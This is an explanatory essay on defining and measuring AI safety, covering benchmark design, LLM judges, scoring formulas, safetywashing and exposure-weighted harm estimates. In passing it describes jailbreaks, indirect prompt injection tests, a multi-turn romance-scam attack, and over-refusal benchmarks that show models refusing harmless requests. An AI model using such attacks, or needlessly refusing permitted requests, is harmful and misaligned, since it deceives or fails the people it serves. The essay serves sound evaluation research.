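Finally, a risk may be acceptable in one use and not in another. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, tells them not to test a model through its programming interface if their claim is about a consumer chatbot. It adds that slang, crisis services and cultural norms differ between regions, which can change what a good response looks like.

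### "Hard Choices" and the vagueness of safety

If safety depends on so many judgements, the word itself may be the problem. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that debates about AI safety suffer from vagueness that mathematics alone cannot remove. They start from an ancient puzzle. If you take grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap? They connect three philosophical answers to the puzzle with three approaches to AI.

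Epistemicists believe that a sharp boundary exists but that we don't know where it is. Dobbe and colleagues link this to the hope that a system can learn what people want by observing their choices. They object that behaviour can be hard to observe, and that observing it may mean surveillance or manipulation. A second school, ontic incomparabilism, holds that no fact about the world could fix the boundary. Dobbe and colleagues associate it with the belief that human values are too varied for any one scheme, and with campaigners who reject whole systems, as some critics of facial recognition do. They doubt that rejection alone can lead to something better. The third school, semantic indeterminism, holds that the boundary lies wherever a community of speakers draws it. Dobbe and colleagues connect this with researchers who write formal definitions of fairness and build tools to meet them. They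 think this only postpones the problem, and cite the European Union's proposed AI rules of 2021, which let providers choose some of the precise technical solutions.

Their own proposal uses an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if people can compare them but neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang tests for equality by slightly improving one option. If careers in law and music were exactly equal for you, an extra $100 a year would make law better, so if it doesn't, they weren't equal. Dobbe and colleagues think developers face choices like this throughout their work, when they decide whom to involve, what the system will represent, how to check it, and what people can do if it fails them. They want developers to settle these choices by deliberating with the people affected, to keep channels open for dissent, and to keep the option of not building the system.

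The advice is sensible, but disagreement about what people want explains why developers need it better than vagueness does. The parents who disagree about frank answers know what the assistant said but want different things, so they aren't arguing over a borderline case. Real vagueness is often easy to deal with. The line between childhood and adulthood is vague, but most countries set the voting age at 18 because having a line matters more than exactly where it falls. Theories of vagueness are also only loosely linked to approaches to AI, since an epistemicist about heaps has no particular reason to trust a system that learns from people's choices.

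*Vagueness as Indecision* (Williams, 2016) explores the idea that being unsure whether a borderline thing is red, or good, is being unsure whether to treat it as red or good. This idea fits release decisions better. Being unsure whether a model is safe would then be largely a matter of being unsure whether to treat it as safe, for example by giving it to pupils. This supports the conclusion that Dobbe and colleagues want, that more measurement may not end the uncertainty, without relying on their three-way map.

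Dobbe and colleagues also say too little about when to stop deliberating. They propose that developers resolve in advance any uncertainty that would prevent the system's successful operation, and leave the rest to the people affected. But "successful" is as unsettled as "safe". A developer may consider an assistant successful because pupils use it every evening, and that use may be what worries a parent. They also claim that every AI system requires a consensus definition of safety, a stronger claim than they need. A company can stop an agent from changing payroll records without its staff agreeing on a general definition of safety.

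### Three definitions for conversations about self-harm

Conversations about suicide and self-harm show how much a test's result can depend on its definition of "safe." Suppose a tester tries three models on 1,000 conversations in which a person at risk asks about ways to hurt themselves. The tester counts how often each model refuses to discuss the subject, how often it withholds dangerous detail, and how often it helps the person reach support by encouraging them to contact someone and giving them a workable way to do it.

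| Model | Refuses to discuss the subject | Withholds dangerous detail | Helps the person reach support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 | 960 | 50 |
| B | 400 | 990 | 550 |
| C | 100 | 930 | 900 |

If safety means refusing, the three models rank A, B, C from safest to least safe. If it means withholding dangerous detail, they rank B, A, C. If it means helping people reach support, they rank C, B, A. Each model is the safest under one definition, even though the conversations are the same.

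Anthropic's November recommendations reject the first definition. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's reason: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." This is the kind of concrete judgement Richardson had in mind, and it is firm enough to overturn a general measure. The table supports it too. Model A scores much better on refusals, but it gives dangerous detail to 40 people and B to only 10, while B helps 500 more people reach support. B does better on both outcomes, so anyone who cares only about those two should prefer it, however they weigh them.

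Choosing between B and C is harder. C helps 350 more people than B but gives dangerous detail to 60 more. Someone who favours a single measure could write

S = h − wd,

where h is the number of people a model helps, d the number to whom it gives dangerous detail, and w how many times worse one such disclosure is than one failure to help. B scores 550 − 10w and C scores 900 − 70w. C comes out ahead only if w is below 350/60, or about 5.8. The formula is useful because it shows exactly what people who disagree about B and C are disagreeing about. It can't tell them what w is, and w might reasonably differ between a public chatbot and a tool that trained counsellors use.

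A tester can also set w without noticing, for example by passing a conversation only if the model both withholds dangerous detail and helps the person reach support. Under that rule, C would pass at least 830 conversations and B at most 550, however the columns overlap. C looks clearly better, but only because the rule treats giving someone a method and failing to mention a helpline as equally bad. Anthropic advises researchers to score such dimensions separately and to report results by severity, which would show the difference between these failures.

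The November post also recommends testing for the opposite fault, needless refusal of harmless requests. Business Standard reports that Anthropic wants psychologists and other specialists to help define an appropriate response, and that it favours long simulated conversations in which one AI model plays the user. A model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In one example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to find a widowed relative a financially secure partner, so that each question looks harmless alone. Ryan lists three priorities from the post for developers deciding where to start: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human experts, and reporting uncertainty. The last two can't correct a definition that rewards the wrong reply.

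Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* shows the approach in practice, with results for older models. It describes tests that divide requests into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous ones. On requests with clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the earlier Opus 4.1 97.2%. On benign requests, Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% and Opus 4.1 refused none. Opus 4.5 therefore did better on the first measure but worse on the second, though the second difference is tiny and may be chance. What these tests count as safe depends mostly on how Anthropic defined "appropriately", so readers need that definition to interpret the 98.6%.

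### Agreeing on particular harms

Defenders of narrow benchmarks can reasonably reply that people who disagree about ultimate goods can still agree on particular harms to avoid. A Catholic and a utilitarian may disagree about why suicide is a tragedy, but both will want a chatbot to withhold methods from a 15-year-old who is planning it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these incompletely theorised agreements, and courts and committees routinely rely on them. If concrete judgements are often firmer than general ones, a benchmark built from concrete cases may have a firmer basis than any definition of safety.

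A benchmark can support the claim that a model seldom gives suicide methods to people who have said they are suicidal, provided that the scoring is sound and the test cases resemble real ones. Nobody has to define "safe" first. A bad result can also be enough to stop a release, because people who want different things from a chatbot can all object to the same failure.

A good result shows less, since a model can avoid every harm on an agreed list and still cause others that nobody listed or that people dispute. People can also agree that something is harmful but disagree about what to give up to prevent it. Everyone who compares B with C may wish that neither model had ever disclosed a method and still choose differently between them.

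People also agree less as the cases become less clear. Anthropic's ambiguous group includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. A novelist may need a believable death scene, and a terminally ill adult in a place where assisted dying is legal may want to know how it works. Some people would call a frank answer to the second request humane, and others would call it dangerous. A developer could leave such cases out and have a benchmark that nearly everyone accepts, but its score would not measure how the model handles them.

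## From a definition of safety to questions and scores

Suppose the parents and counsellors do agree that the homework assistant must not tell a pupil at risk how to commit suicide. The contractor still has to write test conversations, collect the assistant's replies, get them graded and combine the grades into a score, and any of these steps can go wrong.

Two reviews describe how benchmark writers usually handle them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, coded 210 safety benchmarks from machine-learning, language-processing and ethics venues. They read papers in batches until no new patterns appeared, at about 160, and then read 50 more to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. This method is good for identifying problems but weaker for measuring how common they are, because the sample isn't random.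 Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative trends.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models in general, and only 8.1% of them concerned alignment. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model helped cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and coded the 445 that qualified. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse.

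### Writing the questions

Test writers use a definition to decide which questions belong in the test. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of papers defined what they measured, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" as one example. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

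Benchmark writers can also leave out whole kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid from risk management that separates what people know about from what they understand. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks, with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks. Five cover problems that researchers had documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety problems, and two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

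The 81% is less worrying than it looks, because a fixed list of questions can hardly cover harms that nobody has thought of, and red-teamers are better placed to find them. It is more worrying that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out. Without one, a school district can't tell whether a score of 98% covers eating disorders.

The next problem is sampling. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the writers chose all their questions by convenience sampling, which means taking them from whatever data was readily available. In another 27.0%, they chose some of the questions this way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger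 ones. Similarly, if a contractor collected dangerous requests from an online forum for jailbreakers, the test would contain many elaborate attacks but few short messages from unhappy 13-year-olds.

Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the possible questions into groups and draws from each. Stratified sampling is essential for rare harms. If one conversation in 2,000 concerns self-harm, a purely random sample of 1,000 conversations will probably contain none. The contractor would do better to list the kinds of conversation that matter, by age, topic and how openly the pupil speaks, and write questions for each.

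Most safety benchmarks also stop after one exchange; Yu and colleagues counted 143 of 210 (68%) that do. Such a test would miss the romance scam that Anthropic described, in which each question looks harmless alone. One reason researchers prefer single turns is that they take less computing. For that reason, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) left out every task with more than one turn when it compared 56 benchmarks.

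### Grading the answers

Grading is easiest when each question has one right answer. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to the correct one. But pupils don't give an assistant four options to choose from, and grading a free-form reply requires understanding what it means. Researchers often use another language model, known as an LLM judge, to do this.

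A benchmark's format can affect its results as much as its subject does. Desai and colleagues studied what makes two benchmarks rank models similarly, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with free answers. This makes sense because choosing "refuse" from a list is a different task from declining a request in a written answer.

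The evidence on LLM judges is mixed. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) used a majority vote of five judges, which matched the consensus of three people on 92.2% of 500 replies. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two LLM judges and three people rated the severity of 80 samples, and the judges' ratings correlated with people's slightly better than people's correlated with each other (0.82 against 0.78 for final responses). But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies that attackers had provoked and found many of them close to random guessing, depending on which model had written the replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagreed with each other more on some criteria and kinds of harm than on others. Judges probably do well on the kinds of replies their designers had in mind and much worse on unfamiliar ones. This is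 a problem for safety tests because attackers look for unfamiliar replies.

Even a judge that is right 92% of the time can greatly overstate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge is right about 92% of the harmful replies and 92% of the harmless ones. It will flag 92 harmful replies and 792 harmless ones. The published failure rate would be 8.8% when the true rate is 1%, and about nine in ten flags would be false. The contractor could correct much of this error by having a person read only the 884 flagged replies.

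Judge errors that differ between models are harder to notice, and they can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gives harmful replies 4% of the time and the judge catches half of them, while model B gives them 3% of the time and the judge catches nine in ten. A's measured rate is 2% and B's is 2.7%, so A looks safer even though it gives harmful replies more often. A contractor should compare the judge's verdicts with human ones separately for each model.

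People also disagree about what counts as harm. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, the judges and the human consensus differed about harm on 39 replies. Only about 5 of these were plain mistakes by the judges, while about 24 involved borderline severity and 10 involved cultural context. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Getting usable ratings took training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of grading.

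The participants differed over what such disagreement means. One saw it as a flaw to fix, arguing that a test must be reliable before it can be valid. Another thought it reflected real differences, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. This participant wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of opinion.

Each view fits some cases. If two psychiatrists come to agree after discussing what a patient's phrase meant, the discussion has corrected a misreading by one of them. But two groups of parents may still disagree about a frank answer after a long discussion, and a majority vote would only hide that. Raters could try discussion first, and the benchmark's writers could then publish whatever split remains. Li and colleagues note that developers often set a minimum level of agreement and drop the questions that fall below it. This makes the score more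 reliable but removes the cases in which a school district most needs help.

### Combining the grades

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks (79%) combine the grades for individual replies into a pass or fail rate as their only or main result. This is fine when all failures are about equally bad, as when each failure is an agent changing a payroll record it should not touch. It works less well for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, whose single attack success rate covers both copyright infringement and chemical weapons.

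Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those come with a principled reason for the levels. The numbers assigned to the levels can change how models compare. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of their own on teenagers' mental health, using a clinical scale from 0 to 3, and used expert judgement to weight the four levels 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one model fails in 30 situations at level 1 and another in 10 at level 3. Adding up the levels gives each model 30 points. With the experts' weights, the first scores 3 and the second 10.

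A poorly chosen formula can even reward a model for not thinking. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

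A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of records that really are unsafe, so its F1 score is 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives the program a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

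Differences between scores can also be due to chance. If one model fails 20 of 1,000 questions and another fails 30, the difference is one percentage point, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the two models could easily be equally good. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

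Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark writers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions, and explain what they have reused from older datasets. They should also check whether models saw the questions in training, use statistics to compare models, study the errors models make, and justify the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they want writers to explain the ones they skip. Yu and colleagues' ten recommendations overlap with these and add, among other things, that benchmark results should account for how often each kind of request occurs in real use.

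Keeping other skills from affecting the score is particularly hard in tests of agents. InjecAgent measures how well agents resist indirect prompt injection, as one of Gray Swan's tests does. Among the models that Wang and colleagues ran, the share of outputs in a valid format ranged from 38.7% to 100%. An agent that formats its commands incorrectly can't carry out an attack, so counting its invalid outputs as safe would give it a better safety score for being less capable.

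### Safety and general capability

Competence can also inflate a safety score. Psychologists check for this kind of problem by testing discriminant validity, which requires that a test not correlate too strongly with tests of something else. If a new test of honesty ranks people exactly as an intelligence test does, it probably isn't a good measure of honesty.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this check to safety benchmarks. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which models differ most. In symbols, the capability score of model i is

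Cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂,

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j and the w's are the weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. Finally, they compared the ranking of models by C with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Some of the results follow, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

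| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of replies people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
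| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS resembled them at least as closely as they resembled one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A developer could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

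The choice of formula can be enough to turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure of it, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what happened, with lower scores better. Ren and colleagues point out that it splits into two parts:

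Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but always 85% confident. It is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of the first part alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

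A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. For example, an assistant that misreads a dosage table is dangerous, and a more capable one will misread fewer tables. Ren and colleagues accept much of this. In their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they say they do not claim that safety and capability are always separate. They argue that capability researchers can handle the problems that shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the rest. They add that their analysis covers benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores, not diagnostic tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

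That is mostly advice about how to spend research money. A school district choosing an assistant has no reason to care whether its accuracy came from a safety team or from a bigger computer. The correlation should still worry the district, because ten benchmarks that all track capability may amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Capability also raises some risks while it lowers others, as the WMDP result shows, so a high score on ETHICS could come with more knowledge of biological weapons.

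Later work supports part of the finding. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models and, after dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems or too little spread, compared the rankings on the other 48. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Desai and colleagues count this too as a failure to distinguish safety from capability, because a safety score can be predicted from capability just as well when the correlation is strongly negative as when it is strongly positive. By that standard, WMDP isn't distinct from capability either, although Ren and colleagues had cleared it of safetywashing because building a stronger model doesn't raise its score.

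The two studies differ most on bias. Ren and colleagues found low correlations with capability on the three main bias benchmarks they examined, including the version of BBQ in which the passage doesn't contain the answer. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's overall accuracy score behaved more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

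Safety benchmarks on the same subject can also give conflicting results. Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between two refusal benchmarks, or between two bias benchmarks, was often near zero or negative. They don't conclude the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. But a buyer who sees one bias score can't assume another benchmark would give a similar one. Wang and colleagues found the same with agents. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B was best at not carrying out harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records as harmless.

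These correlations also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between those two abilities across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The result also depends on the scoring formula. R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, when Wang and colleagues used balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 when they counted just the harmless records. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a better basis than seven, but the individual correlations are probably less certain than two decimal places suggest.

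### How benchmark developers use benchmarks

The developers Li and colleagues interviewed thought safety benchmarks should be used to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account. But those in industry evaluated their own systems with red teaming, user logs, user feedback and internal tests that they kept changing, rather than with published benchmarks. One participant suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly as publicity, and another worried that good scores create a false sense of safety.

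Participants often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it, and so lost the incentive to improve it. Only one of the five updated a benchmark regularly.

A sample of five people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media, can't show how common this is. But these people have good reason to think well of benchmarks, so their doubts deserve more weight than the same doubts from a critic. Li and colleagues want public benchmarks and internal tests to complement each other, and want information from real use to show when a benchmark needs revision. They also point out that companies seldom let outsiders examine their internal tests.

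### The case for building safety benchmarks

That secrecy is one of the best reasons to have public benchmarks. An internal test may fit a product better, but a school district can't run it, check how it was graded or find out which results the company left out. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, were able to run published agent benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers and find a flaw in one of the scores.

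Public benchmarks also make results comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no protocol that both covered the different aspects of safety and was applied consistently across the leading models. Developers use different attacks, graders and numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can make two results look very different. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Two companies could therefore truthfully publish success rates of 2% and 26% for equally robust models. A benchmark fixes the number of attempts for everyone. *EvalSafetyGap* documents many weaknesses in benchmarks but still calls them indispensable.

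Benchmarks also give developers a shared target. Early refusal benchmarks rewarded models that refused too much, so researchers built benchmarks of over-refusal, or needless refusal. These let any developer measure the problem and work on it. Desai and colleagues found that models which do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do badly on the other, and that OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, agreed far more closely with other over-refusal tests than with any kind of capability test. Benchmarks with other narrow targets can also agree with each other. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test, even after adjusting for general knowledge.

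Benchmarks are most reliable for detecting regressions, which are things a new version does worse than the old one. Suppose a developer updates a model and reruns 1,000 questions. Thirty that the old version passed now fail, and five that it failed now pass. If the update had made no real difference, each of the 35 changes would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new pass, and the chance of 30 or more new failures would be about 1 in 90,000. The developer has good reason to hold the update back and investigate. The questions don't have to represent real use for this comparison to work, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient in the same way for both versions will do little harm.

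Regression tests stay useful even after nearly every model passes. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well. Such a benchmark is nearly useless for choosing between those models. But if an assistant has withheld suicide methods in all 1,000 test conversations for two years, and an update causes it to disclose a method in 12 of them, the developer will want to find out before any pupil encounters the failure.

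## What a low failure rate implies for harm in use

Suppose the homework assistant fails in 2% of test conversations about self-harm and gets 2% of fractions problems wrong. To estimate how much harm each kind of failure will do over a year, the school district also needs to know exposure, which is how often pupils bring the assistant each kind of conversation, and severity, which is the average harm done by a failure in it.

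If pupils have N conversations with the assistant in a year, and a share qₖ of them are of kind k, the assistant meets that kind N × qₖ times. It fails in a share fₖ of those conversations, and each failure does harm sₖ on average. Adding up all the kinds gives the expected harm:

H = N × (q₁f₁s₁ + q₂f₂s₂ + …).

If a million conversations include 500 about self-harm and 900,000 about ordinary homework, a 2% failure rate on both means 10 failures about self-harm and 18,000 wrong homework answers. The two kinds do equal harm in total only if a failure about self-harm is 1,800 times as bad as a wrong answer. Many parents would put the ratio higher, but the district can't learn that from a refusal rate or an accuracy score. Yu and colleagues, who multiply failure rate, prevalence and severity in a similar way, point out that current safety benchmarks report only the failure rate. That rate is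 measured on the benchmark's own questions, which may differ from what pupils ask.

### Weighting failures by exposure

Yu and colleagues calculated the effect of exposure, or how often people make each kind of request, for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. They took its refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and measured exposure with WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For each kind of request, multiplying its share of real requests by one minus the refusal rate gives the share of all requests that are of that kind and that the model would not refuse.

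| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Not refused, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The formula therefore gives about 1.5 in 1,000 for violence and extremism and about 9 in 1,000 for sexual content. The main table in Yu and colleagues' paper instead lists 11.5 and 1.2 in 1,000, which don't follow from the refusal rates beside them. The appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and with those the formula gives 1.2 in 1,000 for violence and 11.5 for sexual content. The main table seems to have both the refusal rates and the results swapped. With either set of refusal rates, the model leaves sexual requests unrefused roughly six to ten times as often as violent ones.

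In the table, the failure rate for sexual content is about 7 times the rate for self-harm, but the number of unrefused requests is about 800 times as high because people send sexual requests much more often.

Exposure can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that their weighting preserves the ranking of models, but this holds only within one kind of request. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of requests across the four kinds, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 83%. After weighting, Opus fails to refuse about 20 requests in 1,000 and Llama about 14, because Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common.

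These numbers are illustrations, and a request the model doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. AIR 2024 gives ambiguous replies a middle grade, which the calculation counts as a failure. The sexual messages in WildChat may include harmless fiction or health questions, which a model ought to answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, and 13-year-olds doing homework would send a different mix of requests. The district would have to estimate its own exposure, perhaps from a small trial.

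A product's number of users can matter more than its failure rate. For their benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated how many conversations a month involve a suicide attempt that caused injury. They multiplied the estimated 5.4 million American teenagers who have used generative AI for mental-health advice by an assumed number of conversations a month, each product's share of users, and the share of teenagers who have made such an attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But ChatGPT had 59% of users and Claude had 3%, so the estimates were about 46,200 relevant conversations a month for ChatGPT and 2,300 for Claude. After weighting for severity and for how far the replies fell short, the researchers put GPT-5.6 Sol's burden of potential harm at about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's.

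Exposure differs twentyfold but burden only fourteenfold, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have done somewhat better per conversation. That difference matters to a parent choosing a chatbot for one child, while the total probably matters more to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first. Neither should rely heavily on the exact figures, because the calculation assumes that teenagers who have attempted suicide use each chatbot as much as other teenagers do, and because the burden is not a count of people harmed.

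### Estimating severity

Severity is usually harder to estimate than exposure. Yu and colleagues estimate it for copyright, where courts award money for harm. They suppose a service with 3.65 million queries a year running GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. About 1% of queries are jailbreak attempts, 0.6% of those succeed, 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

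The 1% makes the result too high because it covers every kind of jailbreak, and most have nothing to do with copyright. Using the typical award makes the result too low, because Yu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of past awards, which gives little weight to the few enormous ones. If awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread they report, the ordinary mean is about $400,000 and the expected cost is about $180,000 a year. In general, a typical failure understates expected harm when a few failures cause most of the damage.

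Yu and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from Dobbe, who co-wrote *Hard Choices*. Multiplying probabilities may suit AI badly, because failures come from the way people, software and institutions interact. The factors in the formula can certainly affect each other. If the assistant is nearly always right, pupils and teachers will stop checking it, and its rare mistakes will do more harm. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear and aviation engineers have the same difficulty but still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and identify the largest risks, provided they add safety margins. That is a fair defence of using the formula to decide what to study first, but not of treating H as a forecast.

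### What a test without failures can rule out

For the worst harms, a test will often find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which would allow 3,000 failures in a million relevant requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

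Whether 0.3% is reassuring depends on the number of conversations. At that rate, a district whose pupils have 500 conversations a year about self-harm could expect at most one or two failures, while a company whose product has a million such conversations could not rule out thousands.

Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance also calls for it when a side effect first turns up after approval, and that the result can make the effect look more common than it is. The rule gives an upper bound rather than an estimate, so a model with 1,000 clean trials may have a true failure rate of zero.

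The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial reports finding none. If a grader catches only half of the harmful replies, 1,000 trials with no recorded failures provide only as much evidence as 500 would with a perfect grader, and the bound doubles to 0.6%.

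Independence is the assumption that testers of AI agents break most often. Suppose a tester runs an agent 40 times in each of 25 scenarios and sees no failures in the 1,000 runs. If the agent behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario, the repeats add nothing, and the tester has really run 25 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate in new scenarios is then about 11%. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and survey statisticians use an approximation for them:

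effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 1,000 runs are worth about 200, and the bound is about 1.5%. The repeats do show how reliably the agent behaves in those 25 scenarios, so they aren't wasted. They just say little about a twenty-sixth.

The assumption can also fail in less visible ways. If one contractor wrote all the conversations, they may all miss the same problems. If the developer retrained the model on the questions it failed and then reran the same test, a clean result shows mainly that the retraining worked on those questions. Attackers choose their requests and keep trying until one works, so a failure rate of one in a million on ordinary requests gives little protection against someone who can find that one and post it online.

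### Lessons from aircraft and cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this limit using a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail once in ten billion hours on average. Observing a failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

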